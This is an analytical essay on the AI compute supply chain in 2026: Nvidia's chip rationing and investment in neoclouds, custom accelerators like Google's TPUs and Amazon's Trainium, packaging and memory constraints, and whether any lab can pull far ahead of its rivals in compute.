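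SemiAnalysis also claims that serving models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. This is surely too high for an average lab, since Anthropic's annualised revenue was only approaching $45 billion in May 2026 and the company was probably using more than a gigawatt. But even a tenth of the claimed revenue would cover the cost of the plant in about six months.

Companies can't solve every problem by spending more, as the missing pipeline in New Mexico shows. Private power is also still less common than the largest projects might suggest. Latitude Media reports that only 3% of the data centers due in 2026 planned to use on-site power alone. Paying more probably works best for a company that can choose among several sites.

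It seems likely that chips still limit the industry's total compute, while power or construction sometimes limits a particular lab. If finished sites were scarcer than chips across the industry, unused chips should be piling up and sellers should be struggling to find buyers who could install them. But in October 2026, Nvidia was still trying to expand its supplies of packaging and other components, and TSMC, which checks its customers' construction progress, could not meet demand. Chips in transit are not good evidence of a site shortage, because some delay between sale and use is normal.

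Power could become a tighter limit than chips in 2028, when TSMC and the memory makers should have more capacity but sites delayed by permit pauses in 2027 would not yet be open. SemiAnalysis estimated before the election that Texas alone would account for nearly 30% of the American data-center capacity due to open in 2028. If power did become the tighter limit, a lab with sites already under construction could keep growing while a rival with more chips on order waited for somewhere to put them.

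## How Nvidia divides scarce chips, and why it may want many buyers

A lab with a finished building and enough electricity still needs chips, and most labs use Nvidia's. If Nvidia sent most of its output to one lab, that would contradict the third premise, that the scarce supply is spread over several labs. Nvidia's executives say they don't favour particular customers, and there is an economic argument that the company gains from having many. Both make it less likely that one lab gets nearly all the chips, but neither implies that the labs get similar amounts.

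### Why Nvidia has to ration

A seller has to ration when it charges less than the market-clearing price, the price at which buyers want exactly as much as it can deliver. Suppose Nvidia can make a million GPUs, but buyers want 1.5 million at its price of $40,000 each. If raising the price to $60,000 reduced demand to a million, Nvidia would take in another $20 billion and could fill every order. At $40,000, it has to choose which orders to fill.

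In August 2026, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by 70% in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028) but said that demand was growing at 100% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Jensen Huang, then chief executive, blamed the gap on TSMC's limited capacity and the memory shortage (Primary Ignition, 2026, *Nvidia Fiscal 2028 Guidance Blows Past Estimates, Sending Shares Up 6% Premarket*). On the November earnings call, the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, again said that demand exceeded supply. She raised the growth forecast to 75%, partly because Nvidia expected to secure more manufacturing capacity (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

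A seller's account of demand is weak evidence, since the seller has reason to sound optimistic and its customers may order more than they need. Rents are better evidence because customers actually pay them. Kress said on the same call that the rent for a B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Customers were also renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs, the older generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, according to 刘 (2026), in *英伟达财报电话会*, an AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call. A cloud company that bought its chips at Nvidia's quoted price can keep most of such an increase. Rent also covers the building and electricity, so it doesn't show exactly what a chip would fetch at auction, but it suggests buyers would pay a good deal more than Nvidia charges.

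Nvidia even kept its prices on many existing orders when its component and manufacturing costs rose. Kress said Nvidia had "honored many of the different POs" (purchase orders) it had already received. Because it absorbed these costs, Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. That would reduce gross profit by roughly $4 billion on the $130 billion of revenue it forecasts for the quarter. The switch to its new Vera Rubin systems probably also accounts for some of the fall.

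Nvidia's new prices will apply from fiscal 2028, when it expects a margin of 72% to 73%. It hasn't disclosed the size of the increase. If costs stayed the same, raising prices by about 4% would move the margin from the middle of the earlier range to the middle of this one. The actual increase may be larger because memory is becoming more expensive, but the extra would cover higher costs, and prices would probably remain well below what the most eager buyers would pay.

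In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang why Nvidia didn't just sell to the highest bidder. "We never do that," Huang replied, calling it bad business practice (Patel, in *Jensen Huang*). He said he wanted customers to be able to rely on Nvidia's quoted prices. This makes sense because cloud companies plan data centers years ahead and would find it hard to borrow for them if chip prices could rise by half before delivery. Higher prices would also make rival chips more attractive.

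The low price weakens the link between a lab's money and its compute. In the earlier two-lab example, the richer lab widened its lead by outbidding the poorer one. Nvidia's practice prevents this when it sells the chips, but the cloud companies that buy them can still charge whatever the labs will pay, so some of the bidding moves to the rental market.

### Orders, forecasts and finished buildings

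Huang told Patel that Nvidia first works with each customer on a forecast, because both chips and data centers take a long time to build. The customer then has to place a purchase order, and he said that talking is no substitute for one. Nvidia fills orders "first in, first out", except that it may serve someone else first to keep its own output moving if a customer's data center isn't ready or other components are missing.

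The summary accompanying 刘's translation describes the November call slightly differently. It says that Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and, when allocating chips, first considers whether a customer has its site ready and its funding in place. Huang had mentioned site readiness only as a reason to adjust the queue and hadn't mentioned funding. The difference may just be in the summary's wording. But if funding does count, a poorer buyer can lose its place in the queue even when everyone pays the same price, and Nvidia can influence which customers have enough funding by investing in them.

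If Nvidia filled orders strictly in sequence, the ratio of compute between labs would change a lot, but only temporarily. Suppose labs A and B have a million H100e each and each orders another million, A in January and B in February, while Nvidia delivers 250,000 a month from January. By the end of April, A has received its whole order and has twice B's compute. B's chips arrive from May through August, which makes the labs equal again. A can keep its lead only by continuing to order ahead of B. In practice, Nvidia has many customers and probably fills several orders at once, so the swings should be smaller.

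Nobody outside Nvidia can check whether it follows the rule. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, warns that Huang is serving his company's interests and has been an unreliable narrator. Bryan Catanzaro, who runs an AI research group at Nvidia, gave an account that fits Huang's description better. He said his teams couldn't get enough GPUs either, and that Huang would tell him, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold" (Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*). This suggests that paying customers come before Nvidia's own staff, but it doesn't show how Nvidia chooses between two paying customers.

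There is some evidence that Nvidia treats its customers unequally. The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, which carries a Reuters report, describes the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed as a partner with priority access to Nvidia's chips, but doesn't explain what the priority involves. Payment terms also differ. In the quarter to July 2026, the average time Nvidia waited for payment rose from 45 days to 60, after staying between 43 and 46 for two years. According to the investor Tunguz, Kress attributed the change to longer payment terms for "certain investment-grade customers" with large orders. A company that can install its chips within weeks may start earning rent from them before it has to pay Nvidia. A customer with longer payment terms can therefore need much less cash to buy chips than another customer paying the same price.

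### Why buyers ask for more than they need

A seller that fills the same fraction of every order gives its customers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose two buyers each need 800,000 GPUs and Nvidia has only a million.

| A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 800,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1,600,000 | 800,000 | 667,000 | 333,000 |
| 1,600,000 | 1,600,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

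If A doubles its order, it gets more GPUs and B gets fewer. If B then doubles its order too, both return to their original shares, but Nvidia now has orders for 3.2 million GPUs when its customers need 1.6 million. Neither buyer can safely order only what it needs while the other is exaggerating.

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang identified this behaviour as one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in final demand cause increasingly large swings in orders further up a supply chain. The swing is worst when the shortage ends, because customers then cancel the orders they placed as insurance. A supplier that built factories to fill those orders is left with too much capacity.

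Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere showed in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) that many rationing rules have this weakness, though some do not. One rule that avoids it has the seller fill every order up to a common limit and divide anything left over among the buyers who want more. If the seller has a million GPUs, A needs 300,000 and B needs a million, then A gets 300,000 and B gets the remaining 700,000. B can't get more by asking for two million, and A has no use for more than it ordered. Proportional rationing would give A only about 231,000, so a common limit would favour smaller labs and pull compute ratios towards one. Nothing in Huang's or Kress's descriptions suggests that Nvidia uses one.

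Filling orders first in, first out instead tempts companies to order early, before they know how much they will need. Asking for a purchase order as well as a forecast makes exaggeration more expensive, at least if the customer can't easily cancel. Checking how much data center space the customer has also helps, as it does for TSMC, since a company with space for 100,000 GPUs can't readily justify ordering 300,000.

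Nvidia also has a reason to appear fair, whether or not every allocation decision is. In early 2024, when Huang assured investors that Nvidia allocated its chips fairly, Fortune (2024) explained that customers who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or turn to AMD. Huang said that the large cloud companies knew Nvidia's product plans, when they would receive chips and how many. Customers who believe this have less reason to inflate their orders.

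### The argument that Nvidia gains from many buyers

Nvidia may treat customers even-handedly simply out of courtesy, but it may also have a financial reason to keep any one of them from becoming too important. The argument for this financial motive has four steps.

1. **A large buyer can bargain.** If one company takes half of a seller's output, the seller can't easily replace its orders, so the company can demand a lower price. John Kenneth Galbraith (1952), in *American Capitalism*, called this countervailing power.

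2. **A large buyer can design its own chips.** Suppose a design costs $1 billion and each chip works out $5,000 cheaper than Nvidia's. A company that needs 200,000 chips breaks even, while one that needs 20,000 loses $900 million.

3. **Small buyers can do neither.** Nvidia barely notices if one of them leaves, and none of them needs enough chips to pay for a design.

4. **A dominant seller therefore gains by keeping many buyers in business.** This can be worthwhile even if it sometimes means sending chips to a small company when a large one would gladly take them.

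The first step is weaker during a shortage. If a hyperscaler threatened to cancel its order in 2026, Nvidia could sell the chips to the next company in the queue. Galbraith thought that countervailing power stopped working when demand was excessive. On this view, selling chips to a neocloud in 2026 would help Nvidia mainly by letting it defend its prices several years later, once supply had caught up.

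The second step also applies during a shortage, because a company that wants its own chip in 2029 has to start designing it well before then. OpenAI is already working on one. On the November call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom chips, and Kress avoided answering directly, according to Tom's Hardware.

The argument applies less obviously to labs than to clouds, since labs rent most of their chips. But a large lab can influence what its cloud companies buy. Huang told Patel that all the growth in Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium came from Anthropic. That is surely an exaggeration, given how many TPUs Google uses itself, but Anthropic is a very large customer for both. If one lab had most of the world's AI compute, its choice of chip could determine much of Nvidia's future revenue. Nvidia should therefore prefer several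 strong labs to one dominant lab, especially one that mostly used other companies' chips.

### What Nvidia has done for labs and neoclouds

When Patel suggested that Nvidia gave chips to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda because it wanted them to exist, Huang said the premise was wrong. But a few minutes earlier he had said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nebius and Nscale would not be where they are. He was willing to help neoclouds with money, if not with a better place in the queue for chips. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, goes further and argues that Huang is bankrolling neoclouds to "engineer a multipolar world", according to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*.

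According to figures Dwarkesh Patel cited in the interview, Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and promised up to $6.3 billion to protect it if other customers don't take its capacity. Nvidia announced with its results that the first Vera Rubin systems were running in August 2026 at CoreWeave and Nebius, as well as at Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If Nvidia had been serving its biggest customers first, the two neoclouds would probably have had to wait.

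By November, Nvidia also had $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds under which it sells them hardware and takes part of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum. If the minimum were $100 million a year and Nvidia's share above it were half, a neocloud that collected $160 million in rent that year would pay Nvidia $30 million on top of the price of the hardware. These agreements let Nvidia recover some of what it gives up by selling below the market-clearing price, without raising its quoted prices. They also give it a direct interest in the neoclouds' survival.

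Nvidia has invested in rival labs too. Dwarkesh Patel cited reports of up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, and Huang said "We don't pick winners", explaining that when he invests in one of these companies, he invests in all of them. He had told Fortune (2025) much the same about chips, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as labs whose models run on Nvidia. As part of the deal in which Nvidia invested in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which buys many of its chips from Nvidia. Franzen (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns*, calls this kind of arrangement circular financing, because a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales.

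Nvidia's sales have become less dependent on its largest customers. Nvidia (2026) divides its data-center revenue into Hyperscale (public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies) and a second category for AI clouds, industry and enterprise. The year-earlier figures below are calculated from the growth rates in Tom's Hardware.

| Data-center revenue | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 | Growth |
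|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | about $35 billion | $60.1 billion | 71% |
| AI clouds, industry and enterprise | about $16 billion | $47.5 billion | 195% |
| Second category's share of the total | 31% | 44% | |

In August, Huang said that a year earlier one lab had been driving the expansion, but several were now growing at the same time. He didn't name the lab, though OpenAI is the obvious candidate.

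These facts fit the argument, but most of them also fit a simpler explanation, which is that Nvidia wants to sell more chips. Huang's account of Anthropic supports the simpler explanation. He said Google and Amazon had won Anthropic's business by investing in it early, when Nvidia wasn't in a position to, and that he wouldn't make the same mistake again. A company with this motive would invest wherever it might otherwise lose sales, whether or not the recipient was behind its rivals. The reported investments don't look like an attempt to even out the labs' compute, since OpenAI, which already had more than Anthropic, was to receive up to three times as much money.

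The second category of sales includes governments, ordinary companies and some of the leading labs, as well as neoclouds. According to 刘, Kress attributed the category's latest growth partly to labs that had begun to build their own data centers. A rising share for this category could therefore mean that Nvidia is selling more to the same few labs by a different route.

### Many buyers can still mean unequal labs

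Even if Nvidia wants many buyers, that may not spread its chips evenly among labs, because most of its buyers are not labs. Huang said that most of what the hyperscalers buy from Nvidia is for outside customers, and those customers include the labs. Suppose Nvidia sends 500,000 GPUs to each of four cloud companies. Three rent all of theirs to lab A, and the fourth rents all of its own to lab B. Lab A then gets three times as many new chips as lab B, even though Nvidia treated its customers identically. This is plausible, since Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave all supply OpenAI.

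Kress expected the leading labs to account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2026, according to 刘. The translation doesn't make clear whether that includes chips the labs rent from clouds. If it doesn't, most of the labs' Nvidia compute depends on what cloud companies do with chips they have already bought. If it does, about 85% of Nvidia's data-center sales support other users, and a lab could grow a lot by outbidding them for rented capacity. Either way, Nvidia's allocation alone doesn't determine how much compute each lab gets.

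A lab also needs far fewer chips to stay in business than to match its largest rival. A lab with a fifth of OpenAI's compute would still buy or rent many GPUs and give Nvidia an alternative to OpenAI. In 2025, for example, OpenAI extended its lead over xAI even though both relied mainly on Nvidia. The two labs may have had different amounts of money or ordered at different times, but any effort by Nvidia to equalize its customers' compute was evidently too weak to stop the gap from growing.

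A seller might even earn more from one dominant buyer. In *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole (1990) analysed a company that sells an essential input to competing firms. Suppose 10 batches of chips would earn their users $10 billion each, or $100 billion in all, while 13 batches would earn only $7 billion each, or $91 billion in all, because competition lowers the price of AI services. The seller would earn the most by supplying 10 batches and charging close to $100 billion for them.

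Suppose the seller has sold five batches to A for $50 billion. It could sell B another five for $50 billion, but if it secretly sells B eight instead, those eight earn B $56 billion, so the seller can charge more for them. A's five batches are then worth only $35 billion. A can anticipate this and won't pay $50 billion. The seller can avoid the problem by dealing exclusively with one buyer, who then has no rival to worry about.

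This result matters less while chips are scarce. If the seller can make only eight batches and has promised four each to A and B, it has none left to sell secretly, so A can safely pay the full price. The shortage thus removes one reason to favour a single lab, just as it weakens large buyers' bargaining power. Hart and Tirole's reasoning would matter more if supply caught up and an extra batch of chips lowered the profits of labs that already had some. Even then, a dominant buyer could bargain hard or switch to its own chips, so it isn't clear that Nvidia would want one.

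The third premise therefore holds for Nvidia, but only in a modest form. Nvidia is unlikely to deliberately let one lab take nearly all its chips, because that would put its later sales at risk. But a twofold or threefold lead in compute for one lab would do Nvidia's business no obvious harm.

### What a new chief executive could change

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Kress became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a longtime director, became chair. Nvidia is considering internal and external candidates for the permanent job, and Jones has said the board doesn't intend to bring Huang back. Five days after the resignation, Kress told investors that "it's business as usual at Nvidia" (Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

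That is probably true for chips already on order. Nvidia has promised to honour those orders at the agreed prices, and it has reserved components for several years ahead. A new chief executive would have more freedom with later orders. If Nvidia charged close to the market-clearing price, it would earn more from each chip, and labs with rich backers could outbid others. Nothing Kress said in November suggests such a change.

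Nvidia's investment in its customers looks more likely to change. *Nvidia Aktie*, an article on a German investor site, reports that Kress promised to review future investments, commitments and guarantees "rigorously". It adds that Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport, expects her to scale back a $500 billion platform for financing purchases of Nvidia's chips. 刘 also reports that she described support for neoclouds as disciplined and selective. Her statements were partly meant to calm shareholders, who were already worried about Nvidia financing its own customers before Huang left.

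A cut in financing would affect some labs more than others. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab depend mostly on their parent companies' money, while OpenAI rents much of its compute from companies that borrow heavily to build, including CoreWeave and Oracle. If lenders wanted more security and Nvidia provided less, OpenAI would probably struggle to keep growing as fast. If Nvidia also considered funding when allocating chips, companies that lost Nvidia's financial support could wait longer for them. Franzen thinks slower expansion is more likely than mass cancellation of existing deals, so compute ratios would change gradually.

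Nvidia may also have lost some of its influence with suppliers. Huang told Patel that Nvidia and TSMC had done business for almost 30 years without a legal contract, relying on trust and "rough justice". He had also persuaded other suppliers to expand by telling their chief executives how large the market would become. In the November call, Kress said that suppliers fully supported the company. If a successor still got fewer wafers from TSMC, the labs that depend on Nvidia would lose compute relative to those that use TPUs or Trainium, even if Nvidia kept dividing its own chips as before.

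## Custom accelerators and other routes around the queue

A lab that can't get enough chips from Nvidia may be able to use ones that Google or Amazon designed. Google's TPUs already provide a large part of the world's AI compute, and Anthropic has signed deals for gigawatts of both TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. So the fourth premise is false if "the shortage" means Nvidia's queue. It is much more plausible if the shortage is of wafers and memory, because TPUs and Trainium need those too.

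### What a custom accelerator is

A custom accelerator is a chip that a company designs mainly for its own data centers. Nvidia's customers run very different programs, so its GPUs can do many kinds of calculation. Engineers program them with Nvidia's CUDA software. A TPU has fixed circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers, as Lupa.cz's *Podívejte se, co asi budí šéfa Nvidie ze spaní* explains. Language models spend most of their time on this operation, so a TPU can run them very efficiently but is less useful for other work.

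Google decides what its TPUs should calculate and how thousands of them connect, and a partner turns that plan into a layout TSMC can manufacture. Broadcom was the only partner from 2015 until MediaTek joined in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Amazon's Annapurna Labs leads work on its Trainium chips. Meta has its own chip, MTIA, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom.

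Only Google's and Amazon's chips provide much compute so far. Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer custom chips, according to Epoch AI.

### TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's Rubin

Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, the 8t for training models and the 8i for serving them. The table compares them with Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU. The petaflop figures (one petaflop is a million billion operations per second) are for 4-bit numbers, the shortest format the chips use.

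| Chip | Peak speed (petaflops) | HBM | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | TSMC process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 12.6 | 216 GB of HBM3E | 6.5 | N3 |
| TPU 8i | 10.1 | 288 GB of HBM3E | 8.6 | N3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 | 288 GB of HBM4 | 22 | N3 |

Trainium3 also uses N3. Its taller memory stacks should give it about 50% more memory than Trainium2 if the stack count and die size stay the same. Amazon markets Trainium more for its low cost than for its speed.

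Nvidia's Rubin GPU is nearly three times as fast as Google's TPU 8t, but Google makes up for this by connecting more chips. It can link 9,600 of the 8t in one tightly connected group, while Nvidia's current limit is 576 GPUs. A looser Google network joins more than a million TPUs across several sites. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with either design, so a lab may not mind that each TPU is slower.

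Software is a bigger obstacle for most buyers. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, describes TPUs as "predominantly managed and served by Google or experts" (quoted in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*), while Nvidia designs for a wider range of customers. A small company with programs written for CUDA may find switching too expensive. The leading labs have engineers who can make the change, and Anthropic already uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs.

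During a shortage, the amount of compute a chip provides for the scarce parts it uses matters more than its speed. TPUs seem to have used memory efficiently in the past. They made up about a fifth of the H100e sold by the end of 2025, yet Google bought only 8% of the world's HBM by value that year. The TPUv7 has 192 gigabytes for 2.3 H100e, or 83 gigabytes per H100e. Nvidia's B300 has about 115 gigabytes per H100e, assuming it provides 2.5 H100e, the figure used earlier for Blackwell chips.

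The newest chips may reverse this. The TPU 8t carries 17 gigabytes of HBM per petaflop and Rubin about 8. The 8t's older HBM3E takes less wafer capacity per gigabyte than Rubin's HBM4, but the 8t still uses about 1.6 times as much memory-wafer capacity for the same peak speed. Comparing peak 4-bit speeds probably overstates Rubin's advantage, since real programs rarely reach them, and the extra memory lets a TPU serve more users at once. Still, moving memory from Nvidia to Google may no longer raise the world's total compute, and could even lower it.

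### What an in-house chip avoids

Google doesn't have to wait for an allocation from Nvidia to get TPUs, and it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. At a gross margin of about 75%, a GPU that sells for $40,000 costs Nvidia about $10,000 to make. If Google's design partner charges twice the production cost of a similar chip, Google pays about $20,000 per chip and can buy twice as many with the same budget.

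But Google gets twice as many only if TSMC and the memory makers can supply the parts. If they can't, the saving mostly gives Google more money to bid for HBM, wafers and data centers. Epoch AI estimates how much of the two scarcest parts each designer used in 2025.

| Designer | Share of the world's HBM, by value | Share of CoWoS capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 58.5% |
| Google | 8% | about 13% |
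| AMD | 7% | 8.6% |
| Amazon | 6% | about 7% |

Amazon's CoWoS share is the four designers' 87% total minus the other three designers' shares. Epoch AI probably understates Google's and Amazon's use a little because it can't see what parts they have in stock.

If Google doubled its share of a fixed HBM supply, other buyers would have to give up 8% of the world total. If all of that came from Nvidia, Nvidia would lose about 12% of its memory. Labs using TPUs would have more compute and labs using GPUs would have less, but total compute would increase little or not at all. In-house chips therefore weaken the claim that labs share a limit much less than they weaken the claim that no lab can get ahead.

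Custom accelerators also don't guarantee higher priority with suppliers. Nvidia's share of HBM was growing, and its use of CoWoS doubled from 187,000 wafers in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025. Google's CoWoS use rose by only about 60%, from 51,000 to 81,000.

### Did packaging or memory hold back TPU output?

Google's slower growth in packaging may mean that TSMC couldn't supply more or that Google ordered less. The most relevant reports are forecasts. Jacobs, in *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028*, relays an estimate by the brokerage Fubon that Google plans to deploy 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028, and that TSMC alone may be unable to meet this demand. This estimate points to a packaging limit in 2028, but doesn't show that one reduced TPU output in 2025 or 2026.

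There is better evidence that Google has been short of operational compute. In March 2026 it told Meta that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted, according to AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026). Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about $8,400 per GPU per month, so five months' rent would cover a $40,000 chip. The rent includes the building and electricity, but Google probably wouldn't pay so much if it could get enough TPUs running.

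This doesn't show which part was missing. It probably wasn't packaging in late 2025, since memory was the tighter constraint then. The missing input may not have been a chip part at all. At a trade fair in September 2026, Google described power as a growing constraint as it links more TPUs together (Lin 2026, *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips*). Designing its own chips doesn't seem to have given Google all the compute it wants, but it hasn't been shown that packaging or memory specifically held back TPUs.

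### What Google gains

TPUs provided about three-quarters of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while every other hyperscaler relied mainly on Nvidia (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*). Google's other chips provided only a little over a million, though without TPUs it would surely have bought more from Nvidia.

Google DeepMind nonetheless had only about as much compute as OpenAI, because it probably had access to less than half of what Google was running. If Google had given it two-thirds, DeepMind would have had about 2.3 million H100e, or 1.3 times as much as OpenAI instead of 0.9 times. Google could have done this without any new chips, but it would have lost cloud revenue or had to cut back other services.

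This is probably the largest reserve any lab could draw on without asking a supplier. Google still buys from Nvidia and plans to offer Rubin systems to its cloud customers, so TPUs supplement its Nvidia purchases more than they replace them.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has gained from Amazon's in-house chips without designing its own. Anthropic says it was using over a million Trainium2 chips in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon deployed about 1.1 million in 2025 and projects another 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic therefore seems to have been using most of the Trainium2 chips in existence, a far larger share than any lab has of Nvidia's output.

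Two agreements that month added much more. Anthropic (2026) announced that it would get "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom. Broadcom told American regulators in a filing that it will supply about 3.5 GW of this, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Two weeks later, Anthropic reached an agreement with Amazon, which Amazon describes as a commitment to spend more than $100 billion over ten years. Amazon also invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

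| | Amazon | Google and Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Up to 5 GW | Multiple gigawatts, about 3.5 GW of it through Broadcom |
| Chips | Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option on later ones | Next-generation TPUs |
| Timing | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | From 2027 |
| Main uncertainty | "Up to" sets no minimum | Use depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success |

3.5 GW would provide about 3.2 million H100e at the rate per gigawatt that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or 2.7 times what Anthropic was using then. Newer TPUs should provide more per gigawatt. However, neither contract specifies that the full amount will arrive before 2028, and the Amazon commitment runs until about 2036.

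### Does selling TPUs to a rival spread compute?

DeepMind can't use a TPU that Google sells or rents to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 1.19 million. Suppose Google then has another million H100e of TPUs to allocate.

| Who gets the new TPUs | DeepMind (million H100e) | Anthropic (million H100e) | DeepMind's compute ÷ Anthropic's |
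|---|---|---|---|
| All to DeepMind | 2.58 | 1.19 | 2.2 |
| Half to each | 2.08 | 1.69 | 1.2 |
| All to Anthropic | 1.58 | 2.19 | 0.7 |

So the sales spread compute, at least between these two labs. They may also widen the gap between Anthropic and a lab such as xAI that relies on Nvidia, since the chips use wafers and memory that could have gone into GPUs.

Whether TPUs leave Anthropic dependent on Google depends partly on who owns them. Anthropic will get some of the capacity through Google Cloud and some as TPUs supplied by Broadcom, according to Verdict. If Google owns the data center, it can keep more capacity for itself when the contract allows. It has less control over TPUs in a building that belongs to Anthropic or a financial partner, and it can't easily take them back if the two companies fall out.

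Even then, Anthropic would need Google for the next generation of TPUs. It can't ask another company to make them, and a lab that has spent years adapting its programs to one chip can't move them all to another in a few weeks. Google is also shortening its TPU development cycle to six months, according to *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026), so Anthropic's installed chips would fall behind sooner if Google stopped selling it new ones.

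Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, so if Google offered bad terms, it could move more of its work to Trainium or Nvidia GPUs, though it would have to find spare ones. Amazon is in a similar position to Google, except that its own models are less of a threat to Anthropic. Anthropic still calls AWS, Amazon's cloud division, its primary provider for training. It seems to depend on Google for the growth of its compute after 2027, but not for its survival. All three kinds of chip come from TSMC and use HBM, so having three suppliers doesn't protect Anthropic if TSMC or the memory makers can't make enough.

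### Intel's packaging

Intel's EMIB, a packaging technology, is the most advanced alternative to TSMC. It places small silicon bridges in the substrate wherever two chips need to connect, so it doesn't need the large interposer that TSMC's standard CoWoS puts under all of them. EMIB-T, a newer version, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help deliver power to HBM.

Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that TPUs and Trainium were adopting Intel's EMIB packaging to different degrees. In June, James (2026) described a reported order from Google for Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs for 2028, and said that SK hynix was testing EMIB with its HBM. If the reported order and Fubon's estimate are right, Intel would package at least a fifth of Google's ninth-generation TPUs.

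Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July that EMIB-T was meeting its yield and reliability targets and that the company was preparing for customers to increase production in 2027 (Asianet Newsable). Tan was describing orders and preparations, and did not report that accelerators were shipping in large numbers. Intel also has an interest in sounding confident about a product it is still trying to sell.

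A designer has to choose between Intel and TSMC before knowing whether Intel will succeed, because a package designed for EMIB-T doesn't fit TSMC's most advanced version of CoWoS. In October, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen EMIB-T and couldn't get enough of it. Wei hinted that it would, but those customers would presumably need a new package design as well as free capacity. Choosing Intel therefore risks delay, as well as the loss of scarce dies and memory if too many packages fail.

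Even with Intel's packaging, Google still needs TSMC to make the TPU's processor dies and the memory makers to supply its HBM. The extra packaging capacity helps only while those parts are waiting to be packaged, as some apparently were in mid-2026.

### A TPU without CoWoS

Google may also avoid advanced packaging by changing the chip. Its reported "Frozen V2" TPU relies on SRAM, very fast memory on the processor die, and doesn't use CoWoS, according to *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon* (Zafar, 2026). Such a chip should need much less HBM, and perhaps none. Morgan Stanley expects early production in 2027 and full-scale production by 2028.

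The drawback is that SRAM takes up a lot of die space. A TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of it, compared with 288 gigabytes of HBM. At 384 megabytes per chip, holding a model with 100 gigabytes of parameters in SRAM would take about 260 chips. Frozen V2 will presumably have more SRAM per chip, but every extra megabyte uses space on a die that TSMC has to make. The design would therefore need less HBM and packaging but more wafers, which could help if HBM is the binding constraint but hurt if wafers are.

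### Samsung's foundry

Samsung makes memory and also manufactures processors for other companies. It has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, although Tesla is also using TSMC for them, and it makes inference chips designed by Groq. The Groq chips are already in production for AI data centers, while the Intel and Terafab projects are still plans.

A second manufacturer doesn't help Nvidia's rivals much, because it is open to Nvidia as well as to Google or Amazon, and Nvidia has more money and larger orders than most. Nvidia effectively bought Groq for $20 billion and is including Groq's technology in its Rubin generation.

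Samsung doesn't have much spare capacity either. By July 2026, customers had booked its 4-nanometre lines through 2027, and Samsung had introduced quotas on some processes, favouring existing customers, according to AI Central. Anthropic has held early talks with Samsung about a custom chip on its newer 2-nanometre process. Even if they reach an agreement soon, Anthropic probably wouldn't have a first chip designed, tested and manufactured until 2028 or later.

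### Terafab

Elon Musk plans to build a complete supply chain. Terafab, a venture of Tesla and SpaceX, is meant to make and package processors and memory on one site for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Musk announced it in March 2026, and Intel joined on 7 April, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026* (2026). If it worked, xAI would be the only lab with its own source of all the scarce parts, which would clearly contradict the fourth premise.

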